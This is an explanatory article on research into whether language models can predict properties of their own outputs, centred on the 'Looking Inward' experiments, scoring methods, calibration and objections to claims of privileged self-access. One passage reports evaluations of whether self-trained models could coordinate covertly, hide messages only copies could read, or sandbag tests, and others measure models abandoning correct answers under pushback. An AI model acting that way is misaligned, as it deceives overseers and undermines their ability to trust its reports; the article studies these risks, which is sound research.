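# Language models predicting properties of their own outputs

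## What a model is asked to predict, and how the answer is scored

In experiments that became much more common in 2024, researchers ask a large language model to predict some feature of a response it has not yet written, such as its second letter, which of two options it would pick, or how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user pushes back. They then give the model the prompt normally and compare its behaviour with the prediction. If a model predicts its own behaviour better than other models can, it may have information about itself that outsiders lack. Much of the research consists of attempts to rule out more mundane explanations.

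The target model is the model whose behaviour is being predicted, and the predictor is the model that makes the prediction. The target can predict its own output (self-prediction), or a different model can predict it (cross-prediction). The self-prediction advantage is how much better the target predicts its own output than the other model does. Many papers call success at such tasks "introspection", but *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) classifies these experiments as "self-modeling" and reserves "introspection" for mechanisms that involve the model's awareness of its own processing.

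### How a response comes about

Language models read and write in tokens, which are chunks of text. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives an average of about 3.5 English characters per token for the company's Claude models. A short common word such as "cat" is usually one token, which the network processes as a unit rather than as separate letters. A model that answers questions about the second letter of "cat" must have learned the spelling in training.

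In a forward pass, the text so far goes through the network's layers once, from first to last, and the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Wolfram Institute's *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* describes writing an essay as repeatedly asking what the next word should be. Models that generate text this way are called autoregressive. There are now also diffusion language models, which start from a full-length masked draft and refine all positions in parallel over a few rounds, as *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) explains. Autoregressive models remain the dominant kind, according to *Diffusion Language Models* (2026), and the argument about computation below applies to them.

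Temperature controls how the software picks each token. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable one, so the same prompt gives more or less the same response. At temperature 1 it picks at random, choosing each token with the probability the model gave it.

Fine-tuning is a second round of training on a narrower set of examples, typically hundreds or thousands, according to Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*. Some self-prediction experiments fine-tune models on questions about their own behaviour, while others use models without this extra training. Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. Each token of this reasoning requires another forward pass, and later passes can use the tokens produced by earlier ones.

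### The question and the thing it is about

The basic design comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. They give the target model a prompt in the ordinary way and record its output, called its object-level behaviour. In a separate conversation, where the model cannot see that output, they ask a hypothetical question about what a particular feature of its output would be if it were given that prompt. The feature, called a behaviour property, is something a short program can compute from the output and that many different outputs can share.

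| Behaviour property | Ordinary prompt | Output | Hypothetical question | Correct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second character | Complete "Early in 1931, the" | Kingdom of Nejd | What is the second character? | i |
| Even or odd | Continue 1, 4, 6 | 2 | Is the number even or odd? | even |
| Among options | Science question with choices A to D | A | Would the answer be B or D? | no |
| Ethical stance | Raise prices (A) or not (B)? | A | Is it the more wealth-seeking option? | yes |

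A forecast is correct if it matches what the model would output, whether or not that output is good. For example, if a model would wrongly continue a number sequence with 2, a forecast that the number will be even is correct.

Binder and colleagues ask the model for a property of its output, such as the second character, rather than the output itself. They point out that a model asked "What would your output be?" could answer correctly by ignoring the hypothetical wrapper and responding to the prompt inside. A model that cannot represent its own behaviour would then pass. When the question is about the second character, a model that ignores the wrapper outputs "cat" when the right answer is "a". On their conference poster, they describe the property as forcing an extra computation on top of the behaviour.

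Asking about a property of the response doesn't always stop a model from succeeding by ignoring the wrapper and just answering the question inside it. One of the properties tested is the first word of the response, and when the response is a single word, the two are identical. Results on second characters or ethical stances are therefore better evidence than results on first words of short answers.

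They also forbid chain of thought. Otherwise a model could write "I would say cat, and the second letter of cat is a", and the experiment would measure spelling. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) imposes the same ban in a test where models predict the k-th word of their own response, for k from 1 to 10. The ban stops a model from writing out its response first, but the network may still work out the response internally in a single pass, so the ban does not guarantee, as the paper claims, that the model cannot simulate itself. Models can also solve some fairly hard problems in a single pass. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, forced to answer at once, solved 45% of a set of relatively easy competition mathematics problems.

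### Scoring a forecast: cat, bear and bat

Take a model that, when asked to name an animal at temperature 1, outputs "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. Binder and colleagues use this example to explain what a good forecast looks like. The second character of "cat" is "a", and so is that of "bat"; for "bear" it is "e". The property erases the difference between cats and bats, so their shares add up:

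P("a") = 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70, and P("e") = 0.30.

A perfect forecast of the second character is therefore "a" with probability 70%, although no single animal has that probability.

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of forecasts that are correct. Binder and colleagues compute it against behaviour at temperature 0, where the model always outputs "cat" (taking each animal to be one token), so "a" is the only correct forecast. Against samples at temperature 1, a predictor that always guesses "a" would be right 70% of the time, and no other fixed guess could do better.

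Accuracy rewards a predictor for naming the likeliest answer and gives it no credit for knowing how likely that answer is. A predictor that answers "a" in 70% of its own samples and "e" in 30% has the distribution exactly right, and yet, matched at random against samples of the behaviour, it agrees with them only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The blunter predictor that always guesses "a" gets 70%. So there is good reason to measure the distribution separately, and this is what calibration means here: how closely the probabilities in the forecasts match the probabilities in the behaviour. (In most other writing on language models, calibration compares a model's confidence with how often it is correct about the world.)

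To measure calibration, Binder and colleagues took 1,000 prompts, sampled the behaviour and the forecasts 20 times each at temperature 1, and added up the probabilities of all outputs that share a property. They sorted these probabilities into bins, took the absolute gap between average behaviour and average forecast in each bin, and averaged the gaps, so a perfect score is zero. In the animal example, a predictor that always answers "a" gives 100% to an answer whose true probability is 70%, and 0% to one whose true probability is 30%. Both forecasts are off by 30 points, so it scores 30. The measure can miss some errors, because an overconfident forecast and an underconfident one can cancel out if they land in the same bin.

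A raw accuracy figure means little without a baseline. The usual one is the mode baseline, which always gives the most common answer to that type of question, regardless of the prompt. If the animal prompt were the entire test, the baseline would answer "a" every time and score 70% at temperature 1. No fixed guess could score higher, so the test couldn't show that a predictor was better than the baseline. Real tests use many prompts. Suppose that over a hundred different animal prompts at temperature 0, the most common second character is "o", which occurs 35 times, in answers like "dog", "fox" and "wolf". The baseline would then score 35% and get the "cat" prompt wrong, and a predictor that used the particular prompt could score much higher.

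For properties with two possible values, the baseline can be very high. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always guessing "even" scores 80%, and a predictor with 78% accuracy has shown no knowledge of how the model responds to particular sequences. Binder and colleagues count a failure to beat the baseline as a failure of self-prediction. Beating it is necessary but not sufficient, because a predictor can do so with general knowledge of which prompts tend to produce which answers.

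Refusals complicate the comparison between trained and untrained models. Binder and colleagues drop a prompt if the target model's ordinary response breaks the required format, but they count a refused or malformed prediction as wrong. Models without their fine-tuning refused about half of the hypothetical questions. An untrained model's low accuracy therefore reflects both wrong predictions and refusals, and training can raise the score by reducing refusals, even if the predictions get no better.

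Some experiments ask for a rate instead of a single answer. For example, in *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would give up a correct answer under pushback in various academic subjects. They scored the forecasts mainly by correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the forecasts rise and fall with the true rates from subject to subject. A model that answers 0% for every subject gets a zero because its forecasts don't rank the subjects. Correlation doesn't measure how close the forecasts are to the true rates. Forecasts of 10%, 20% and 30% correlate perfectly with true rates of 50%, 60% and 70%, even though each is 40 points too low. Blandfort and Pawar therefore also report the average error and whether the forecasts run too high or too low.

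### One forward pass against many

An autoregressive model needs about 500 forward passes to write a 500-token response, and it has to run them in order because each token depends on the ones before. Engineers can speed this up by caching earlier work or by having a process that needs less compute draft several tokens for the main model to verify together. *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that these methods reduce the compute per step, but the model still cannot settle a token until it has settled the previous one.

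A one-token forecast without chain of thought gets one forward pass. That may be enough for the animal question, though barely. Producing the word "cat" itself takes one pass, so the network would have to arrive at "cat" early enough to have layers left for working out its second letter.

In early experiments, Binder and colleagues asked models to predict what the main character's name would be if they wrote a detective story of around 500 words. At 3.5 characters per token, the story would be about 850 tokens long. The network cannot do the work of 850 successive passes, each using the output of the last, in a single pass. Most of the models tested did no better than the mode baseline on this and similar properties, such as the sentiment of a film review and the length of a text. The researchers suspected that predicting these properties would require simulating too many tokens at once.

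How far into the response a property reaches matters more than how long the response is. The first word of an 850-token story is available after one forward pass. The detective's name probably appears in the opening sentences, perhaps twenty passes in, and the culprit's identity may depend on nearly the whole story. A model can predict properties that depend on more than the first word only if it can reach the answer without writing the text.

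A process is computationally irreducible if the fastest way to learn its state after a million steps is to run all million. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update by a simple rule. They showed that a simpler rule can still predict coarse features of an irreducible process, although the simpler rule was trivial for the one automaton in their study that had been proven irreducible. By analogy, a model might be unable to predict the wording of a review it is about to write but still predict that the review will be favourable.

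### Four ways to get it right

In **self-simulation**, the network computes all or the beginning of the response it would give, then determines the property from that before it outputs anything. In the example, it computes "cat" and then "a". Binder and colleagues proposed this as the likely mechanism behind their results. It should work for short answers and fail for long ones, and it doesn't require the model to have stored knowledge about itself.

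With a **self-model**, the network holds a compact representation of its own tendencies, such as "I favour common pets" or "I give way when users insist", and derives the forecast from that without computing the response. Long responses call for this sort of shortcut. It need not involve observing the process that produces the behaviour. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to make choices for 100 invented agents with random preferences and then asked it for those preferences. The model could report them accurately by using facts stored during fine-tuning, without observing how it makes the choices.

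A predictor may rely on what it would say itself, whichever model the question is about. If it would say "cat" and is asked for the second letter of another model's output, it will answer "a", which is correct if the other model says "cat" or "bat". Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) point out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that a model is always most similar to itself, so its answers should fit its own behaviour best even if it has no special access to its own workings. If this explanation is right, a very similar model, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point, should predict that behaviour almost as well. A model can also combine similarity with self-simulation by simulating itself and using the result as a guess about a similar model.

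**General knowledge of AI assistants.** Training text contains a lot about how chatbots behave, and assistants behave alike in many ways. A model can therefore predict, as an informed person could, that it would refuse a dangerous request or keep its answer to a simple arithmetic problem when challenged. The natural check is to ask an otherwise identical question about capable AI agents in general instead of about "you". Blandfort and Pawar included this check, along with forecasts based on other models' measured behaviour, made without querying the target model.

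## Models trained to predict themselves, compared with models trained to predict them

A model's success on hypothetical questions might come from general knowledge of AI assistants, or from patterns in its training examples. Researchers can test this by training a different model on the same examples and checking whether it predicts the first model equally well. Binder and colleagues did this in *Looking Inward*, posted as a preprint in October 2024 and published, with narrower claims, at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. Three of the four models they tested predicted themselves clearly better than other models could, but they were still wrong about half the time, and the advantage did not extend to the more useful questions one might ask a model about itself.

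### What counts as introspection

Binder and colleagues define introspection as the ability to access facts about oneself that do not follow, by logic or induction, from one's training data alone. Nobody can check every derivation, so they use a test with two conditions. The target model must report the fact correctly when asked, and a stronger model given the target's training data and the same question must fail to report it.

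The paper illustrates this with sample facts. "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" has the same form as the questions in the experiments, since the model has to work out an answer and then extract part of it, but the fact isn't introspective because many models could work it out. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" is about the model itself, but the model probably got it from its fine-tuning data or prompt.

The preprint also gives the example "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication", which Binder and colleagues later cut. If the model's training included a lot of negative feedback on its multiplication, this report is not introspective, because another model could reach the same conclusion from that feedback. Without such feedback, the report could be introspective.

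The definition leaves open how the model gets at the fact, so self-simulation and a self-model would both qualify.

Taken literally, the definition excludes almost everything, because someone with enough computing power could rerun the training and obtain the model itself, apart from random elements such as its starting weights. The test avoids this problem by measuring what an actual second model predicts correctly, but it is looser than the definition. The second model is given examples of the target's behaviour rather than the target's full training data, and Binder and colleagues assume that these are roughly as good. They acknowledge that a second model's failure to predict a fact about the target doesn't prove that the fact can't be derived from the training data. When GPT-4o is the target, one of the second models is Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which they consider less capable, so that comparison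 doesn't satisfy the condition about a stronger model.

Binder and colleagues were more ambitious in their preprint than in the conference paper. In the preprint's abstract, they defined introspective knowledge as knowledge that originates from internal states, and they speculated that a model might one day report whether it has feelings or desires. In the conference abstract, they dropped both points and described the subject as one specific capability. They explicitly excluded emotions and self-awareness from the paper's scope and mentioned moral status only in an appendix, where they also conceded that the ability they found has no practical applications. They kept the title, the claim of privileged access, and the statement that models can offer "reliable self-information" in certain domains. That statement overstates the reliability of models that are right about half the time.

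### How the comparison works

The experiment uses twelve datasets, six for training and six for testing.

| Kind of prompt | Training datasets | Held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a sentence | Wikipedia sentences | Story sentences |
| Continue a sequence | Countries; colours | Animals; English words |
| Choose between two options in a dilemma | Seeking wealth; seeking power | Short-term reward; survival instinct |
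| Answer a multiple-choice question | ARC (science questions) | MMLU (academic subjects) |

When Llama is the target, for example, Binder and colleagues first record the original Llama's behaviour on the training prompts, excluding those it refused, and turn it into about 30,000 hypothetical questions with known answers. They then fine-tune Llama on these questions in a single pass, to make memorisation less likely.

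This training slightly changes how Llama responds to ordinary prompts, so the researchers record the self-trained Llama's behaviour again and train GPT-4o to predict it, using the same number and mix of questions. Both models then answer hypothetical questions from the held-out datasets, and the researchers score the answers against the self-trained Llama's behaviour. This should slightly favour GPT-4o, because it was trained on the behaviour of the exact model it is tested on, while Llama was trained on the behaviour of an earlier version of itself.

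Testing on held-out datasets rules out success by memorising answers, but it doesn't require much generalisation. The properties are the same in training and testing, and each held-out dataset closely resembles a training dataset. For example, a model that has learned to continue a list of countries and report the second letter needs to do the same with a list of animals.

Binder and colleagues also swap the roles and train Llama to predict GPT-4o. If they had compared the two models only at predicting Llama, Llama might have done better because its fine-tuning worked better. They trained it through a different company's service, with a method that adjusts a small set of added weights, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning works. But if Llama were the better-trained predictor, it should also beat GPT-4o at predicting GPT-4o. Likewise, if GPT-4o were better at spelling or following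 instructions, it should predict both models better than Llama does. A general difference in skill therefore can't explain a result in which each model predicts itself better than the other model does.

### Each model predicted itself best

That is the result they got for GPT-4o and Llama. The accuracies below are for held-out datasets at temperature 0.

| Target | Predicting itself, before training | Predicting itself, after training | Other model predicting it, after training |
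|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.3% | 37.3% | 0.8 points lower |

The self-prediction advantage is 12.8 points for GPT-4o and 16.7 points for Llama. GPT-4 also predicted itself better than other models predicted it, though Binder and colleagues compared it with fewer models to save computing power. For all three models, the advantage held across most datasets and properties.

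GPT-3.5 is the exception, with an advantage of only 0.8 points when predicting itself. This is statistically significant but too small to matter, and it disappears on new prompts from the datasets used in training. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5 is so bad at identifying some properties of its answers, such as the second character, that a more capable model can predict them better. If so, information a model has about its own answer is of little use unless the model can also work out the property from it.

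The rise from before to after training is weaker evidence than the gap between models, because part of it comes from fewer refusals. The gains also vary a lot by property:

| Property | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 41.5% | 63.2% | 28.4% | 67.3% |
| Third word | 7.4% | 8.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| Second character | 19.0% | 49.8% | 19.1% | 47.6% |
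| Even or odd | 40.4% | 60.7% | 57.7% | 63.2% |
| Starts with a vowel | 64.3% | 74.4% | 51.2% | 64.0% |
| Ethical stance | 78.0% | 86.8% | 60.4% | 72.7% |
| Among options | 77.5% | 92.3% | 84.6% | 89.3% |

Training barely improved predictions of the third word, and GPT-4o's did not beat the mode baseline. GPT-3.5 got worse at predicting whether its number would be even or odd, with accuracy falling from 60.4% to 45.9%.

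Accuracy dropped sharply after the first word. In a separate breakdown, trained GPT-4o correctly predicted the first word of its response 61.6% of the time, the second word 15.1% and the third 8.6%. The figures for Llama were 67.3%, 12.2% and 6.1%. Accuracy declined more gradually for characters, with GPT-4o scoring 58.4% on the first, 49.3% on the second and 38.7% on the third. This roughly fits the idea that a single forward pass gives the model good information about the first token of its response and little about later ones.

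Binder and colleagues varied the amount of training data and found that GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off early. It was 30.8% after 1,000 examples, 34.7% after 5,000, 35.2% after 10,000 and 35.1% after 30,000, while Llama predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy. When GPT-4o predicted GPT-4, its accuracy levelled off at 36.2%, compared with 49.6% for GPT-4 predicting itself. More examples of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap, although a different training method might have.

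The 35.1% is higher than the 31.8% in the main comparison, even though both are for GPT-4o predicting Llama after training on 30,000 examples. Binder and colleagues don't explain the difference. If the higher number is right, Llama's advantage is about 13 points instead of 17, which is still substantial.

Blandfort and Pawar later repeated this sort of training with 30,000 examples and newer models, and confirmed that it raises self-prediction accuracy. On held-out data, Llama 3.3 70B improved from 45.8% to 73.6% and Qwen3-30B from 34.2% to 70.2%.

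The advantage over other models has been harder to reproduce on other tasks. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train models from three open-weight families, rewarding good answers to a wider range of questions about their own behaviour. One type asked whether a given edit to a prompt would change the model's answer. Overall scores improved, but the trained models had no consistent advantage over other models in predicting themselves. This doesn't contradict the 2024 result, because the questions are quite different from predicting second characters and first words. It does show that a model can get better at predicting itself without gaining an advantage over other models.

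Researchers also disagree about what the advantage means where it appears. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, for example, attributes the advantage to a model's access to its own learned abstractions and finds no evidence in it that models are aware of their own processing.

### Knowing how likely an answer is

The training examples contained only the target's most likely answer to each prompt. An example might show that the second character was "o", but never that it was "o" in 70% of samples. If a model's forecasts still reflect these probabilities, the information must have come from somewhere other than the labels.

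Binder and colleagues tested this at temperature 1 with their measure of calibration, the mean absolute deviation, where lower is better. For the second character of Llama's responses to animal sequences, the deviation was 23.0 without training and 8.7 after self-prediction training. Cross-prediction training brought it down only to 21.3. They ran the same test on other properties:

| Property | GPT-4o untrained | GPT-4o cross | GPT-4o self | Llama untrained | Llama cross | Llama self |
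|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 20.6 | 22.7 | 6.2 | 23.4 | 24.0 | 3.1 |
| Second character | 18.3 | 20.9 | 12.5 | 23.0 | 21.3 | 8.7 |
| Ethical stance | 45.6 | 42.4 | 6.9 | 24.8 | 19.5 | 25.3 |
| Among options | 26.4 | 18.0 | 11.9 | 14.0 | 17.0 | 12.9 |

For GPT-4o, self-prediction gives the best calibration on all four properties. For Llama, its advantage is large on words and characters but small on multiple-choice options. On ethical stance, Llama's self-prediction is worse calibrated than cross-prediction and no better than with no training. So Llama can predict which option it would choose in a dilemma with 72.7% accuracy and still predict poorly how often it would choose it.

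The researchers also point out that the self-trained models were well calibrated on their second and third most likely answers, with deviations between 3.4 and 4.5. Small deviations are easier to achieve on these answers, because the second most likely answer can't have a probability above 50% and the third can't exceed a third. On the most likely answer, the deviation was 12.3 for Llama and 22.1 for GPT-4o.

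Calibration is still some of the better evidence in the paper. Learning only a rule such as "the second letter of an animal is usually o" would not explain why the model is more confident on prompts where its own behaviour is more consistent. Binder and colleagues take this calibration as a sign that the model simulates a distribution of possible answers when it makes a prediction.

### Forecasts after the behaviour changes

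If a model learns a set of facts about itself during self-prediction training and its behaviour then changes, those facts will be out of date, and its forecasts should still describe the old behaviour.

To test this, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned the self-trained GPT-4o again on 1,000 ordinary responses written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used another model's responses instead of random text so that the new behaviour would still be sensible. None of these examples contained a hypothetical question. They then checked whether GPT-4o's forecasts matched its new behaviour or its old behaviour on held-out prompts where the two differed.

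The forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

| Property | Matches old behaviour | Matches new behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| First word | 22.5% | 43.6% |
| Second character | 23.7% | 33.8% |
| Third character | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| Ethical stance | 24.0% | 76.0% |
| Among options | 33.6% | 66.4% |

The percentages in each of the last two rows add up to 100. The answer is yes or no and the test includes only cases where it changed, so every prediction matches either the old behaviour or the new. Random guessing would score 50%, so 76.0% on ethical stance is clearly above chance.

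GPT-4's predictions also matched its new behaviour more often than its old behaviour (33.6% against 12.2%). Llama's predictions were less consistent. They matched its new behaviour more often on average (30.4% against 19.5%), but when it was asked whether its answer would be among certain options, they matched its old behaviour 69.6% of the time.

These results count against the idea that the models mainly recite facts they learned about themselves during training. They fit better with a model that works out its likely answer anew for each forecast. But the experiment has no cross-prediction control. Binder and colleagues argue that another model trained on the same data would be unlikely to change in the same way on new prompts, and so couldn't predict the changes. They didn't test this by training one.

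Models also began to lose their ability to predict themselves when trained on more than 1,000 examples of the new behaviour. Early tests suggested that mixing in some self-prediction questions would help, but the researchers left these out to keep the design simple.

*Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a related effect in models trained to explain their answers. After training, the explanations fit a model's new behaviour better than its original behaviour, even though the training labels stayed fixed. The effect appeared in several open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

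### What the models could not predict

The properties in the main experiment are those that models have some ability to predict. In earlier experiments Binder and colleagues tried six others, and most models failed to beat the mode baseline on them:

- the name of the main character in a story
- whether a film review would be positive or negative
- the length of a response
- whether a biasing remark in the prompt had influenced the answer
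- whether the model would change its answer if the user asked "Are you sure?"
- whether its answer to a question would be correct

The main evaluation excludes properties that no model could predict, because they leave no advantage to measure. That is reasonable, but it means the average accuracy of 49% is for a selected set of fairly easy properties.

Some of these failures are less informative than others. In the response-length example, the prompt asks for a short paragraph on photosynthesis and the choices are 1 to 10 words, 11 to 20 words and more than 20. Nearly every response will be longer than 20 words, so always guessing "more than 20" would almost always be right, and self-knowledge could hardly improve on it. In the film example, the prompt gives a film's title, director, year and country and asks for strong approval or strong disapproval. If the model knows nothing else about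 the film, its verdict may be close to arbitrary.

The question about "Are you sure?" is a better test and matters more in practice. Users would like to know whether a model abandons its answers under mild pressure, and a model with a compact description of its own tendencies might be expected to predict this. In the preprint, Binder and colleagues report that self-prediction was right 74.5% of the time and cross-prediction 76.5%, so the target model had no advantage in predicting this behaviour. Both predictors were more accurate than the models in the main experiment are on average. The conference version omits this comparison.

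Self-prediction training did not carry over to most other tests of self-knowledge either. Binder and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o: the original, the self-trained one, and a control fine-tuned on similar tasks with worked examples in the prompt, so that it could learn the format without needing information about itself.

On the Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of tests of what a model knows about itself and its circumstances, the original model scored 0.47, the control 0.49 and the self-trained model 0.48. In one of the dataset's tasks, models predict the tokens they would output. The self-trained model scored 0.41 on this task and the other two each scored 0.26, but the task is almost the same as the one the self-trained model was trained on.

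The three models also had to say whether they had been swayed by a biasing remark, whether they would give in when asked "Are you sure?", and whether their answer would be correct. All nine accuracies fell between 47.3% and 55%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

The last tests came from OpenAI's evaluation suite and covered potentially dangerous abilities. If a model can predict itself, copies of it might be able to coordinate without communicating, or hide messages that only they can read. The self-trained GPT-4o was not meaningfully better at either. It was also no better at sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test.

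### Objections to how they ran the experiment

One objection is that self-prediction training may only teach the target a simple rule that its outputs follow, such as repeating the last item of a sequence. Binder and colleagues reply that a capable model trained to predict the target would learn the same rule from the same examples, so the target would have no advantage. This reply is convincing for rules that are easy to spot. It also fits the finding that cross-prediction levelled off after 10,000 examples, since GPT-4o should have found any simple rule by then.

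The target may also have known more about itself before training started, for instance because it had memorised descriptions of its own behaviour. The researchers respond that untrained models predicted themselves poorly, with only GPT-4o scoring slightly above the mode baseline. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the untrained models refused many questions and a refusal doesn't show that a model lacked the information.

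A more serious possibility is that training makes the target's behaviour more predictable. If a model starts giving the same few answers to most prompts, its forecasts of those answers will become more accurate even without any improvement in self-knowledge. In a test of demographic bias, Blandfort and Pawar attributed Llama's entire gain in accuracy to its behaviour becoming more predictable.

Binder and colleagues address this by removing some test prompts so that the answers are about equally varied before and after fine-tuning. GPT-4o's forecasts then match its new behaviour 36.3% of the time and its old behaviour 21.3%, almost the same as without the correction. However, this correction applies only to the experiment in which they changed the model's behaviour. For the main comparison, their best defence is that the rival model is trained and tested on the target's behaviour after fine-tuning,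 so it should also benefit if that behaviour has become easier to predict.

A large grid in the paper's appendix compares every model's forecasts with every model's behaviour. The self-trained Llama's forecasts match the original Llama's behaviour 49% of the time, exactly as often as they match its own, so its score can't be due to its behaviour having become more predictable. The objection is stronger for GPT-4o. Its forecasts match its own behaviour 50% of the time but the original GPT-4o's only 40%, so up to ten points of its accuracy could come from the change in its behaviour. GPT-4o still predicts the original GPT-4o ten points better than Llama does, since Llama's forecasts match that model's behaviour 30% of the time.

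The wording of the questions is another problem. In the main experiment, GPT-4o was asked what "you" would answer even when it was being trained to predict Llama, so the questions seemed to be about GPT-4o while the correct answers were about Llama. This might have confused the models trained to predict others and made the models trained to predict themselves look better by comparison.

Binder and colleagues tested whether the word "you" affected accuracy for one pair of models. They replaced it with "another model" when both training and testing GPT-4o to predict GPT-4. GPT-4o's accuracy rose only slightly, from 34.9% to 35.7%, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 48.6% accuracy.

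But the models trained to predict another model may have kept predicting their own behaviour, however the question was worded. The grid includes nine such models, and the predictions of all nine matched their own behaviour better than their target's. After training on Llama's behaviour, GPT-4o matched Llama 32% of the time and itself 42%. After training on GPT-4o's behaviour, Llama matched GPT-4o 37% of the time and itself 45%. Part of this may be a side effect of the training, which can shift a model's ordinary behaviour along with its predictions. The predictions of the GPT-4o trained on Llama matched the original GPT-4o only 32% of the time. Still, these models did not learn to predict their targets very well, so the cross-prediction scores may underestimate how much one model could learn about another from the same examples.

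## What an advantage over another model can and cannot show

After training on the same examples, GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own outputs more than ten points better than the other model could. Binder and colleagues conclude that the models have privileged access to facts about themselves. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Both predictors saw the same evidence about the target model.
2. Neither lacked the ability to do the task.
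3. Apart from that evidence, the target had nothing to draw on except access to itself.
4. So the target's advantage came from access to itself.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes this comparison as the standard test for privileged access. The conclusion follows from the premises, but all three premises are less certain than they seem. "Access to itself" is also vague. It could mean that a model monitors its own processing, or only that the network making the forecast is the one that would produce the answer.

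### The same examples are not the same evidence

The two models trained on the same number and mix of hypothetical questions. But suppose Llama continues a list of countries with "Somalia", so the correct second letter is "o". This example agrees with what Llama would say anyway. After enough such examples, Llama can learn one general rule, which is to work out its own answer and report the second letter.

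GPT-4o might have continued the list with "Peru". From the example, it learns only that the second letter of Llama's answer is "o", which fits Somalia, Poland, Jordan and more than twenty other countries. GPT-4o has to learn the task and also infer which countries Llama tends to name, mostly from single letters. A fairer test would also train it on Llama's complete answers.

The best reply to the worry that GPT-4o had too little evidence is that its accuracy levelled off after 10,000 examples. This reply is weaker if the worry is about the kind of evidence, because the extra examples were just as narrow as the earlier ones.

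Binder and colleagues could also reply that anyone who makes this objection has conceded their point, because if Llama can predict which country it would name without seeing examples, it has something that GPT-4o lacks. That seems right, but the size of the advantage depends partly on how little information GPT-4o was given, and it might shrink if GPT-4o were given more.

The absence of an advantage is also hard to interpret. In *Would this change your answer?*, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B each learned to predict how a changed prompt would affect the other's answers as accurately as it predicted the effect on its own. Perhaps neither model had private information about itself, or perhaps the training examples taught both models everything useful for the task.

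### Two regressions that agree with each other

Swapping the roles of GPT-4o and Llama controls for general differences in ability, but it can't reveal a handicap that affects whichever model is predicting the other's outputs.

An online commenter on the paper explained this with an analogy from statistics. A linear regression fits a straight line to data, while a logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. If you randomly split a dataset in half and fit both kinds of regression to each half, the two linear regressions may well agree with each other more than either agrees with the logistic regression fitted to the same half. They would agree because they have the same form, not because linear regression is introspective.

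The analogy becomes stronger if it also copies the training design. Suppose the regressions estimate a student's chance of passing an exam from hours of study. For a student who has studied for an enormous number of hours, the two straight lines might give 108% and 111%, and the S-curve 97%. An S-curve fitted to the straight line's outputs gets closer to them, but it can never follow the line past 100%, however many points it is fitted to. A straight line fitted to the S-curve's outputs can't follow the bends either.

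So each kind of regression predicts its own kind best, the advantage holds in both directions, and more data stops helping beyond some point. Binder and colleagues found the same pattern in language models and took it as evidence of introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* makes a similar point about models that learn to explain internal activations. A model's forward pass already works in its own representational space, while another model has to translate first, so an advantage follows from the architecture.

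A decent reply to this is that being the same network is evidently not enough for accurate self-prediction. The model also has to work out its answer without outputting it, then extract a letter from it. Two linear regressions fitted to the same data agree automatically, but Binder and colleagues found that language models not trained to predict themselves did about as badly as the mode baseline.

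However, fine-tuning may only have taught the models to read the question differently. A model could learn to treat "If someone asked you for the next country, what would the second letter of your response be?" as "What is the second letter of the next country?" It would then choose a country and find its second letter, just as it would if asked for the second letter of the capital of France. The word "you" would not affect its answer, but the model would still predict its own outputs better than other models do, because the predictions are scored against its own answer to the plain question.

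Whether that counts as self-knowledge depends on one's view of self-knowledge. *Can LLMs Introspect?* mentions a philosophical account on which people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. To find out whether I believe it will rain, I think about the weather, not about myself. On that account, a model that ignores "you" and just answers the question is using a legitimate method. It gets true information about itself, such as that it would pick the wealth-seeking option, without any representation of itself.

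A near-identical model provides a better test of whether a model has private information about itself than a very different one does. If the near-identical model predicts the target as well as the target predicts itself, the information isn't private to the target. An earlier study by Song and colleagues included such near-identical models among 21 models without self-prediction training, and found no significant difference between how well they predicted a model and how well it predicted itself.

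### What else the target might be using

In some experiments, the target model has information that the other model lacks. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers help others predict its behavior better than another model's explanations do. Part of this advantage could come from access to its own written reasoning, although Gemma 3 models, which don't write any, also had an advantage. Binder and colleagues avoid this problem by forbidding chain of thought.

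Facts that a model picks up during training are harder to exclude. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, discuss experiments in which researchers change something inside a model and check whether its self-reports change to match. The researchers hope that the intervention changes the internal state, which then changes the report. But the intervention may change the report by a route that bypasses the state.

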